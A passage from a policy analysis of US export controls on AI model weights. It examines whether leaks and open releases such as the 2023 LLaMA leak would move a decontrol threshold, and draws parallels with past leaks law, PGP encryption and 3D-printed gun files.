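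Decontrol would also have saved some compliance costs. Harithas counts 19 certification and policy requirements for data-centre operators with worldwide approval, and calls the cybersecurity controls on model weights the strictest. An operator that no longer hosted any controlled weights might have saved a lot, although it would still have had to meet the chip requirements.

ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, complained that regulating closed models but not equivalent open ones created a "glaring and counterproductive imbalance". The complaint suggests that decontrol was worth something to closed developers, but lobbying is a cheaper way to get it than releasing a model. A company that wants to export a model can apply for a licence, use an exception or ask the government to change the rule, so d cannot be larger than the cost of the cheapest of these that would work. The government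 abandoned the rule four months after the complaint, and a company that had given away a valuable model to escape it would have regretted doing so.

The most obvious beneficiary of a moving threshold is a closed developer whose model falls just below the newly published one, but that developer would probably still prefer that the better model had stayed private. Suppose that Heron, Alder and Birch from the earlier example belong to three different companies. Alder scored 75 against Heron's 80, so under the preamble it needs no licence once Heron is public. But a customer who was considering Alder can now get a better model for free, so Alder's owner gets permission to export just when the product has lost much of its value. The owner may still earn something from technical support, or from a task at which Alder happens to be better.

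Birch's owner does better. If Heron's training method stays secret, Note 2 decontrols Birch while it is still ahead of everything the public can download, so it keeps its price. The difference between the preamble and Note 2 therefore affects the incentive as well as the security risk. Comparing abilities mostly decontrols products that the release has just made less valuable, while comparing operations can decontrol products that have kept their value.

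Neither of these companies can publish Heron, because neither owns it. They could compensate Heron's owner for publishing it, perhaps with computing time. But if Birch's owner does so, Alder is decontrolled too, and vice versa, so each would rather wait for someone else to do it. This free-rider problem tends to get worse as the number of beneficiaries grows. The fourth premise is most plausible for a company that owns both a model it could publish without serious loss and a better or more specialised one that it wants to export. Large developers with several models fit that description, but most leakers and most foreign developers do not.

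### Ten holders and a 5% chance each

Even without any incentive, a release becomes likely when enough people are able to make it. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. They assume that all the members want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of what that is. If the action is harmful, most members will see this and hold back, but the most optimistic member may misjudge it and go ahead. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody is optimistic enough to act.

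The probability is easy to calculate if the members decide independently. If each of N members has a probability q of acting, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose ten parties hold a model that would move the threshold, and each has a 5% chance of releasing it. The chance that none of them releases it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

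Bostrom and colleagues derive q from the size of the errors people make. In one of their examples, an action has a true value of −1, and each member's estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each member has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. With four members, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

This model does not require anyone to gain from decontrol, so it supports the claim about rule-setting power but not the claim about incentives. A moving threshold makes a release more consequential, though, because the most optimistic of the ten holders decides whether the public gets that holder's model, and the same decision may lift controls on the closed models of the other nine, who thought releasing such models was a bad idea.

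The model also shows how a weak incentive could add up. If decontrol raises each of the ten parties' chance of releasing from 5% to 6%, the chance of at least one release rises from about 40% to 46%. If it affects only one party and doubles that party's chance to 10%, the combined chance rises to 43%. Similarly, if 500 very trustworthy employees have access to the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 39%.

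These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the parties decide independently. Suppose again that each of the ten parties has a 5% chance of releasing. If they all respond to the same events in the same way, either all of them release or none does, and the chance of at least one release is only 5%. If no two of them would ever both release, the chance is 50%. The overall chance could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range.

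Real developers do not act independently. They read the same safety research and compete in the same markets, and a misuse scandal could make them all cautious at once. Employees of one company also work behind the same security system, and a good one lowers every employee's chance of leaking. These shared influences tend to push the true figure below 40%.

People can also learn from one another's restraint. If nine other companies hold a comparable model and none has published it, the tenth has some reason to suspect it has overlooked a danger. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' theoretical model, members who understand their situation should require more than a positive estimate before they act. The estimate should exceed 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two members, and 1 with four. The discussion under *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong,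 makes the related point that members in the basic model are naive by definition because they do not update on what the others do.

This caution helps only among people who are trying to do what is best for everyone. A company that publishes to win customers may understand the curse and publish anyway. It could even be more inclined to publish if its competitors hold back, since the only good open model on the market attracts more attention than one of ten.

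A 40% chance of release is also not a 40% chance of harm. The unilateralist's curse makes a release too likely only if the release is a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who acted alone may historically have done more good than harm, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War.

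## Leaked weights: the LLaMA case and whether a leak counts as publication

An anonymous forum user leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, almost two years before the United States tried to control the export of any weights. There was no licence requirement for the leak to remove, so the value of decontrol (d in the model of a distributor's choice) was zero for everyone involved. The case therefore can't show whether decontrol tempts people to leak, but it does show how quickly a leak becomes irreversible. Its numbers also allow a test of what a moving threshold would have done. The result of that test depends on whether leaked weights count as published, which is unclear under American export law.

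### One week of gated access

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few researchers could afford to train such models, and that their lack of access was holding back work on bias and false information. To prevent misuse, Meta licensed the weights for noncommercial research only. It decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories could have them.

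A week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the weights. In a torrent, people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The Verge and CyberScoop date the post to Friday 3 March, while Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to the Thursday. The user, "llamanon", posted in a thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

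shawwn (2023), an independent researcher who helped to spread the weights, described the next few hours in an interview. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and he told everyone about it. Meta disabled it within two hours, at around two in the morning, when he was at a party with friends. He went down to the basement and spent 90 minutes copying the weights to a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people then got the model from his copy.

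Meta did not deny the leak in its statement to Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also started asking websites to remove copies. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against shawwn's download script, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, most of them other users' copies. Such notices work only on companies that obey them. They made the weights less convenient to find, but could not remove the torrent or the copies on people's own computers.

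The leaker's motive is unknown. shawwn doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee and thought an approved applicant had passed the files on. The personal link in the torrent would fit that explanation. Meta could presumably have traced the link, so leaving it in looks like a mistake and suggests that the leaker had not thought hard about being punished. The choice of thread is only weak evidence that the leaker wanted a better chatbot to play with, because people who want to spread a file also post where they expect an audience. shawwn's own reasons are clearer. He wanted to try the model, enjoyed outwitting the takedown and believed that the technology would do far more good than harm.

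Meta's approval process also created many possible leakers, and their small individual chances of leaking add up, as they did for the 500 employees in the earlier example. Assuming independence is more reasonable here than for ten competing developers, because the recipients worked at different institutions and mostly did not know what the others would do.

### What people built with the weights

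At first, according to Analytics India Magazine, even the smallest version of LLaMA needed about 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than almost any home computer had. Over the following weekend, people compressed the weights enough to run the model on an ordinary gaming card. Poor default settings in the sample code that came with the model also made it repeat itself, and many early users decided LLaMA was no good until shawwn and others corrected them.

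Three projects that appeared within four weeks of the leak show how little it cost to build on the weights:

| Date (2023) | Project | What it added | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | llama.cpp | A program that runs LLaMA on ordinary processors | None |
| 13 March | Alpaca | Training to follow instructions | Under $600, including data |
| 30 March | Vicuna | Training on chatbot conversations | About $300 |

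Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote llama.cpp, which let people run LLaMA without a graphics chip. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University started with 175 examples of instructions and answers written by people, and had a closed OpenAI model generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Training the smallest LLaMA on the generated examples took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the resulting model's answers with those of the OpenAI model without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times.

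LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, made Vicuna by training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. In *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, grade several chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called the evaluation unscientific and said GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code.

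People who had the weights could skip the original training, which LMSYS puts at 135,000 chip-hours for the 13-billion-weight model. At the $2 an hour that shawwn mentions for such a chip, that training would have cost about $270,000, or 900 times the cost of turning the model into Vicuna.

Not all of this resulted from the leak. VentureBeat reports that Stanford had Meta's approval, so Alpaca would probably have existed anyway. Its makers asked Meta for guidance before releasing their own weights. LMSYS at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to obtain the original separately. This formally complied with Meta's licence, although anyone could get the original from the torrent. VentureBeat credits the leak, rather than Meta's own release, with giving developers around the world full access to a model of that quality.

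### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that the weights would spread. They complained that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop them from sharing the weights, and whether it had since changed its policies. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws, and they proposed no new law.

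Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). Meta presented the release as support for open innovation. Zuckerberg argued that an open model lets more developers build with the technology and more people find and fix its problems. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) contrasts this with OpenAI, which used to publish its models but decided that doing so was unwise.

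The leak may have contributed to the open release of Llama 2, but the argument over openness at Meta seems to have started earlier. Fortune (2024) describes a debate at Meta in the summer of 2023 over whether to release Llama 2, after the leaked LLaMA had become popular with developers. That popularity may have influenced Meta's managers. However, The New York Times (2023) reports that Meta's lawyers and policy staff warned Zuckerberg that open release could put powerful technology into the wrong hands and attract regulators. It then describes a meeting in late January, before Meta announced the first LLaMA, at which he told executives that he had decided on a new direction for AI. The senators also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta had commercial reasons to publish Llama 2 with or without a leak, and nobody outside the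 company can say how much the leak influenced the decision.

### A moving threshold in 2023

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained the largest model, with about 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion fragments of text. By the formula in the January 2025 rule, this took

6 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ × 1.4 × 10¹² ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

which is about 180 times below the rule's limit of 10²⁶. The training run occupied 2,048 chips for about 21 days. The same chips would have needed more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

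If the 2025 rule had existed in 2023, the leak would not have freed anyone from a licence requirement. LLaMA was too small to need a licence, and so was every closed model it could match for roughly the same amount of computation.

Suppose instead that the United States had controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²³ operations or more, with the same exemption for models weaker than the best published one. OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM-540B would have needed licences, because the best open models of the time were weaker than any of them. If the LLaMA leak counted as publication, T, the number of operations needed to match the best published model, would have risen to about 5.5 × 10²³, since Touvron and colleagues had described their training method in detail.

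| Closed model | Operations | Ability compared with LLaMA-65B | Preamble (ability) | Note 2 (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | Weaker | Free | Free |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | Similar | Depends on the benchmarks | Licence needed |
| PaLM-540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Similar | Depends on the benchmarks | Licence needed |

GPT-3 is the easy case because even the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat it on most tests, and training GPT-3 took fewer operations than T. The 4chan leak would therefore have let OpenAI export GPT-3's weights, although OpenAI had nothing to do with the leak.

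For the other two, much would have depended on officials. LLaMA-65B did better than both on most tests of common-sense reasoning but a few points worse on a large multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, so whether it was more powerful depends on how one weighs these results. Under Note 2, Chinchilla would have missed the exemption by only about 8%, so a slightly higher estimate of T would have exempted it.

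OpenAI would not have gained much from decontrol. GPT-3 was nearly three years old, and anyone could now download a better model. GPT-4, which OpenAI launched eleven days after the leak, would have stayed under control because it was much stronger than LLaMA. This matches the earlier argument that comparing models by ability mostly decontrols products that have just lost their value.

Excluding leaks from the test would have delayed decontrol by about four and a half months. Meta deliberately published Llama 2, which was better than the original LLaMA, so the threshold would have passed GPT-3 by 18 July even without the leak.

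### Whether leaked weights are published

Section 734.7(a) of the EAR treats technology and software as published once the public can get them without restrictions on further dissemination. A lawyer could read the condition about restrictions in two ways.

On a strict reading, the leaked LLaMA was never published. Meta's licence restricted redistribution, and the company told GitHub that nobody could distribute its property without written permission. People could easily download the model, but sharing it still infringed the rights Meta claimed.

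This reading excludes too much. Copyright restricts the copying of almost every book in a library, yet the section expressly lists libraries as places where information is published. Many open-weight models also come with conditions. Llama 2's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes the model on to include the licence, and it forbids certain uses. If any legal condition on copying counted as a restriction, few models would qualify as published. The phrase more plausibly refers to limits on who may receive the information, such as a confidentiality agreement or a list of approved readers.

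Meta originally released LLaMA's weights only to approved recipients, which is the best argument that this release was not publication. But anyone could download the leaked weights by torrent without signing anything, so in practice they were available to the public.

The section doesn't expressly require the owner or the government to authorise publication. It applies only to "unclassified" material, so a leaked military secret doesn't qualify however many people have read it. The drafters evidently knew how to exclude one kind of leak and did not exclude the others. An official who wanted to keep leaked weights controlled could still argue that a theft cannot create an exemption, but would have to read that condition into the text.

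A leaker who puts controlled weights on a foreign website would normally be making an unlicensed export. But if posting them without limits makes them published, the act that would have broken the rule also removes the weights from its scope. The 2025 rule explicitly allowed this result when developers published their own models. The definition has no separate provision for thieves, so they would have to be punished for another offense, such as breaking into a computer, stealing a trade secret or sending the file to an accomplice abroad before posting it.

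The more natural reading is that weights anyone can download from a torrent count as published, at least for people who had no part in the leak. That reading is far from certain, and a careful exporter would want written confirmation before relying on it.

### The State Department's 2015 proposal

The State Department has tried to settle the same question for weapons through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which it administers. The ITAR control military items and the technical data needed to make them but, like the EAR, exempt information in the public domain. They list several ways information can enter the public domain, including through bookshops, libraries and open conferences. Only one listed route, unlimited distribution in some other form, expressly requires a government agency's approval.

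In June 2015 the State Department proposed that any technical data or software released to the public without authorisation would not be in the public domain. The authorisation could come from the State Department itself, the Defense Department's review office or another official with the power to give it. The State Department presented the proposal as spelling out an existing requirement.

The proposal's second part covered people who had not leaked anything themselves. Exporting such material or making it available to the public would have become a violation if the person knew that the original release was unauthorised. Reposting a leaked drawing would therefore have been a violation for someone who had read news reports about the leak, but not for someone who didn't know the drawing had been leaked.

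If the department had applied this approach to LLaMA, the torrent would not have decontrolled the weights, and shawwn would have broken the law by copying them to his server. But the authorisation had to come from the government, so the same restriction would have applied to an owner who published its own data without asking as to a thief who leaked it. Meta would therefore have needed government approval to release Llama 2.

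Critics objected that people would need the government's permission to speak, and that readers usually cannot tell whether a document on a public website has been cleared. In June 2016 the State Department adopted other parts of its 2015 proposal but deferred the new definition of the public domain to a later rulemaking. That definition contained a clear rule against leaks. The Commerce Department revised section 734.7 at the same time without adding an authorisation requirement.

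### Classified documents and trade secrets

Two other bodies of American law have had to decide what happens to a secret after a leak, and they reached opposite answers.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, provides that an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the same or similar information. When WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House told federal employees that the cables were still classified and could not be read on ordinary office computers, even though the public could read them in newspapers.

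One reason for this policy is that official confirmation can itself do harm, since a foreign government may suspect that a leaked document is genuine without being sure. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed the government to refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, although journalists and a European court had already concluded that it had. This reason hardly applies to weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it and see how good it is, so an adversary learns very little from its decontrol.

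A second reason applies better to model weights. If leaks declassified documents, any clerk with access could decide what the government keeps secret. An availability test gives distributors the same power to set the rules. Secrecy law prevents this by keeping a document's legal status separate from its availability, and the government accepts that some restrictions will be futile as a result.

Under trade-secret law, by contrast, information loses protection once it is generally known, even if a thief made it known. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. American courts saw early on that the loss of protection could reward people for posting stolen secrets online.

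The Religious Technology Center, which controls the scriptures of the Church of Scientology, sued several critics in 1995 for posting confidential texts on the internet. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, a federal judge in California was troubled that any user could destroy valuable rights by posting, and that an anonymous or penniless poster might leave the owner with no one to hold liable. The judge therefore refused to let the defendant, a former Scientology minister named Dennis Erlich, rely on his own postings to argue that the texts were no longer secret. But the judge held that other people's postings of the texts did count. The Center obtained an injunction on its copyright claim but not on its trade-secret claim.

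A judge in Virginia reasoned similarly in *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma*. She considered the texts effectively in the public domain because they had been on the internet for ten days and in an open court file for more than two years. She wrote that the person who first posts a secret might be liable, but that people who merely download it are not.

The closest parallel to the incentive argument is the trial judge's reasoning in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. The association licensed the system that scrambles films on DVDs. In 1999, Andrew Bunner was one of many people who posted DeCSS, a program that defeats the scrambling, online. The association sued in California, arguing that DeCSS contained its trade secrets. The judge ordered Bunner and others to take the program down, reasoning that if posting destroyed a trade secret, thieves would have a reason to post what they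 had stolen as quickly and widely as possible.

California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that such an injunction could be compatible with free speech, but it assumed for the sake of argument that DeCSS still contained a secret and sent the case back for the lower court to check. In 2004 the Court of Appeal overturned the injunction. It found that the program had spread so quickly, to so many interested people, that there was probably no secret left to protect by the time the association asked for the order. The trial judge's concern about incentives was reasonable, but it had no bearing on whether the information was still secret. The Court of Appeal added that an obscure or short-lived posting might not have the same effect.

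The courts compromised by treating the wrongdoer differently from everyone else. Erlich could not benefit from his own postings, and the first poster might have to pay damages, but the public was free to use what it had found. This works fairly well against a thief who wants to use the secret commercially. It would do little against someone who leaks weights to loosen export controls, because the leaker's goal is to free other people from the controls, and a court order barring the leaker from exporting would not prevent that. As the *Netcom* judge saw, damages are also little use against a poster whom nobody can identify.

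Copyright survives any number of unauthorised copies, which may be why Meta relied on it when it asked GitHub to remove the LLaMA script. But it isn't clear that Meta has a copyright in the weights, since an algorithm set the numbers rather than a person.

### Later leaks

Before LLaMA, in October 2022, intruders took the source code and weights of an image generator from NovelAI, a small American company, and these also ended up in a torrent. The cases after LLaMA resemble it more closely than NovelAI's does.

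On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It did unusually well on tests, and people suspected that it came from Mistral, a French developer. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had made that model by training Llama 2 further. Mensch did not demand the copy's removal but suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit the company.

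In July 2024 a torrent of Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 appeared about a day before Meta released the model. If a moving threshold had been in force, the leak would have raised it about a day early.

| Leaked language model | Date | Training operations | How far below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | March 2023 | 5.5 × 10²³ | About 180 times |
| Mistral's "miqu" | January 2024 | At least 8.4 × 10²³ (for Llama 2) | Up to about 120 times |
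| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 2.6 times |

None of these leaks changed an export rule, because the United States had no rule on weights yet. The government never enforced the 2025 rule, so a leak in 2025 or 2026 that moved its threshold would not have affected exporters. A theft would have moved the threshold only if someone had also posted the weights.

The leaks of these three models are also weak evidence about the leaks that would matter most under a rule like the 2025 one. Meta had sent LLaMA to outside researchers, Mistral had given its model to a customer, and Llama 3.1 was about to become public. To raise a threshold of 10²⁶, someone would have to leak a model that its developer guards much more closely. Fewer people can copy such a model, and they would risk more by leaking it.

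## Publishing before the rule arrives: encryption software and printable guns

Nobody knows why an anonymous user posted the LLaMA weights, but Philip Zimmermann and Cody Wilson published under their own names and explained their reasons. Zimmermann released an encryption program in 1991, and Wilson released designs for a plastic pistol in 2013. Both hoped to publish before the laws they expected came into force. No rule provided that publication would bring decontrol in either case. Their cases can show what some people will do without such a rule, and how governments respond once the files are widely available.

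### How to recognise a pre-emptive release

A pre-emptive release can defeat an expected restriction in two ways. So many people may hold copies that enforcing the restriction achieves little, though it stays in force until officials abandon it. Or the law may exempt published material, as section 734.7(a) of the EAR does, in which case the restriction does not apply to the release and officials do not need to abandon it.

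A leak is a release without the owner's permission. It can also be pre-emptive if the leaker wants to defeat a coming rule, but none of the model leaks described earlier is known to have had that aim. A company that posts a model to win customers is practicing ordinary open publication, even if a new rule appears a month later. Timing alone is weak evidence of motive. Llama 2 came out six weeks after the senators' letter to Meta, but the company's reasons for releasing it seem to predate the letter.

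Whether a release was pre-emptive depends on the publisher's intent, so the best evidence is what publishers said at the time. Even those statements can mislead, because people who fear prosecution may say less than they mean. Later accounts can mislead too, because campaigners who win may remember a clearer plan than they had, and Zimmermann's case has both problems.

### PGP and Senate Bill 266

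Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that ordinary people could send email that governments could not read. In early 1991 the US Senate was considering a counter-terrorism bill. One clause, reproduced in EFF's *Senate Bill 266* (1991), called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of encrypted messages when the law authorised it. The clause was non-binding, and its sponsors said it would not change the wiretap laws.

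In the *PGP User's Guide*, dated 5 June, Zimmermann (1991) quoted the clause and warned that a binding version would force manufacturers to build in "trap doors". He argued that society had a growing need for PGP and added, "That's why I wrote it." He asked readers to give copies to all their friends and upload the program to as many bulletin boards as possible.

The guide therefore connects the Senate's proposal with the need for PGP, but it does not explicitly say that mass distribution would defeat a future law. Zimmermann made that point later. His *Author's preface to the book* (1995) described a race to release PGP before such software became illegal, and an effort to "preempt" its suppression. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a 1996 court case, he wrote that he had given PGP away "to inoculate the body politic".

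These later accounts fit the guide well enough to count PGP as a pre-emptive release. Zimmermann had written part of the code in 1986, so the bill was not his only reason. According to Garfinkel's *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, the bill inspired Zimmermann to finish a program that had already taken years.

The Senate was about to drop the clause anyway. On 7 June, two days after the date on the guide, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, announced that a replacement bill omitted it. EFF's *Senate Anti-Encryption Bill Withdrawn* (1991) describes a meeting that week with the staff of Senator Patrick Leahy, whose subcommittee was central to the issue. Zimmermann himself attributed the removal to an outcry from civil-liberties groups.

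Export law caused Zimmermann more trouble. He had promised in the guide not to export PGP where that was illegal. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalled sending it to two friends. One posted it to a network used by peace activists around the world. The other posted it to an internet newsgroup and, at Zimmermann's request, marked it "US only". The tag was only advisory, though Zimmermann believed it controlled where the message went.

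Twenty years later, in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world but could not say so during the criminal investigation, because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. That is hard to reconcile with the "US only" tag, unless he hoped for foreign users and wanted someone else to do the exporting. Either way, a publisher's promise not to export is weak evidence of his hopes when admitting them could put him in prison.

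The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years. In November 1994 its officers detained him at Dulles airport, near Washington, and by his account refused to let him call a lawyer. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. They gave no reason and warned people not to infer a change of policy, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

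### The program as a book

While Customs was investigating him, Zimmermann tried to make the export rules inapplicable. In March 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a $55 book. It used a typeface that scanners could read, so a buyer abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the working program. Zimmermann reasoned in the preface that banning the export of a book anyone could find in a library would be politically difficult.

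MIT Press had asked the State Department in January to confirm that the book was outside its control. After getting no answer, the publisher wrote again to say it would go ahead unless it heard back within ten days. Zimmermann told the court in 1996 that the department still had not replied. In other cases officials had accepted that encryption code printed in a book was in the public domain. But when the engineer Philip Karn asked to export essentially the same code as one such book on a floppy disk, they classified the disk as a defence article.

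The exemption thus depended on the medium, although the contents were the same. Nobody could use printing to exempt a large AI model, because at 1,000 numbers a page the weights of the largest LLaMA would fill 65 million pages. Printing is also no longer necessary, since posting on a public website now counts as publication under section 734.7(a).

### Nine years from PGP to looser rules

PGP's spread did not automatically end export controls on encryption. Until 1996 the State Department licensed encryption as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that under munitions law officials did not have to consider whether a refusal would be effective, so they could block a sale even if the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere.

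They relaxed the controls in steps, mostly by raising the permitted length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message:

| Year | What companies could export fairly easily |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Approved products with keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1998 | Products with keys of up to 56 bits |
| 2000 | Products with keys of any length, for most private customers |

Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 a personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month. There are about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as many 56-bit keys, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to try them all. By 1998 a purpose-built machine had found a 56-bit key in under three days, and customers wanted 128-bit keys.

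The permitted length rose over time, like the threshold in the 2025 rule on model weights, but only when officials decided to raise it. Even the 2000 rules kept some controls. Companies had to submit each product for a one-time technical review and report many exports afterwards. They still needed licences to sell most non-retail products to foreign governments, and the easier treatment did not cover seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. People who posted open-source encryption code only had to notify the government.

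### What changed the government's mind

Commercial pressure was probably the main reason the United States loosened its export controls on encryption. Diffie and Landau report that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that separate domestic and foreign versions of a product were expensive to maintain. As online business grew, companies lobbied harder and Congress began to listen. In 1999 five House committees passed SAFE, a bill to relax the controls. The administration then announced similar changes itself, which let it keep the power to revise them.

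The White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) gives the official reasons for the new encryption policy. Steinberg wanted American firms to be able to compete with foreign ones, and John Hamre of the Defense Department described his department as a heavy user that needed strong encryption. Hamre denied that the policy was a relaxation. The government decontrolled encryption even though Attorney General Janet Reno acknowledged that more terrorists and criminals would use it as a result.

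Foreign products strengthened the companies' case. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 167 of them with strong ciphers. They published the survey and summarised it for Congress on 10 June 1999, three months before the announcement. CSPRI, their university's research institute, describes the work in *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules, though it is judging its own project.

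A count of products is weak evidence of their quality or of how many people used them. The Cato Institute, which opposed the controls, quotes a Commerce Department report that rated American encryption better overall. The report relied on a classified survey of 28 products. The analysis of the foreign products was blacked out in the public copies, so outsiders could not check whether they were comparable substitutes.

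Policy changes abroad had a more visible effect in 2000. In June the European Union ended encryption export controls among its members and close partners, including the United States. On 17 July, nine years after PGP became public, the Clinton administration dropped its licence requirement for the same countries.

Litigation probably had its greatest effect on the rules for source code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program online, won on free-speech grounds in a federal trial court and again on appeal. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government issued the new rules first and had the case declared moot. Diffie and Landau think officials were relieved to avoid a Supreme Court ruling. That would help explain why the 2000 rules were so generous to people who merely posted code.

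PGP's contribution to ending the controls is harder to estimate. It was free to anyone from 1991, but the controls lasted until 2000, so the availability of one strong program was not enough to end them. PGP did show officials how hard it was to control software that volunteers shared, and the investigation made Zimmermann famous. Zimmermann recalls that a retired employee of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, told him the agency had worried that PGP's source code would teach others to write such programs.

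His larger claim, that PGP "ignited" the decade of conflict that ended the controls, plausibly describes the publicity. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* instead emphasises a coordinated campaign by industry, privacy groups and technologists. PGP also overlaps with foreign competition as an explanation, since volunteers from several countries rebuilt it in 1992 with a Swiss cipher, making it partly a foreign product. Most likely, PGP made the argument that the controls were futile more vivid, but businesses that stood to lose sales got the rules changed.

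### The printable pistol

Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to design guns that anyone could make on a 3D printer. He was open about his purpose, and the group asked on its website how governments would behave if they had to assume that every citizen could get a gun through the internet. In early 2013, while Congress was debating limits on ammunition magazines, the group published files for a printable 30-round magazine. It named the design after Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, who had just signed such a limit into law.

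That May, Defense Distributed posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with a nail for a firing pin. According to Forbes, people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. Within days, the State Department ordered the group to take down ten sets of files while it decided whether posting them had broken the ITAR, the export rules for weapons. Wilson complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

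Wilson, like Zimmermann, had domestic law in mind but ran into trouble with export law. This happened to both because American law does not generally require a licence to publish, but anything on a public website is available to foreigners, which gives the export agencies grounds to regulate it.

Defense Distributed asked the department for a formal ruling, waited almost two years and sued in May 2015. The department ruled the next month that the Liberator files needed a licence. It also proposed the definition of the public domain described earlier, which would have excluded unauthorised releases.

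In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let Defense Distributed repost the files while the case continued. The court reasoned that if the group reposted them and later lost, the files would stay online essentially forever, whereas a delay would restrict its speech only temporarily. The court knew that copies were already circulating. It treated the irreversibility of release as a reason to keep the control in place, whereas in the incentive argument irreversibility helps the distributor.

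The State Department then settled in the summer of 2018, for reasons unrelated to the number of copies. It agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to pay almost $40,000 of its legal costs. The files went back online on 27 July. Several states sued, and on 31 July a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement from taking effect. He eventually ruled that the department had not followed the required procedures.

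### A rule that ignores the downloads

The government was meanwhile moving most civilian firearms from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, which American gunmakers had long wanted. This was a problem for officials who wanted to keep printable guns under export control, because under the Commerce rules, files on a public website would count as published and need no licence.

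Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) solved it by adding section 734.7(c). The bureau shared the worry that unchecked access to such files would leave the government unable to see who was making guns. The new paragraph keeps software or technology under the EAR despite publication if

- it is for producing a firearm, or a frame or receiver, of a type on the Commerce Department's list
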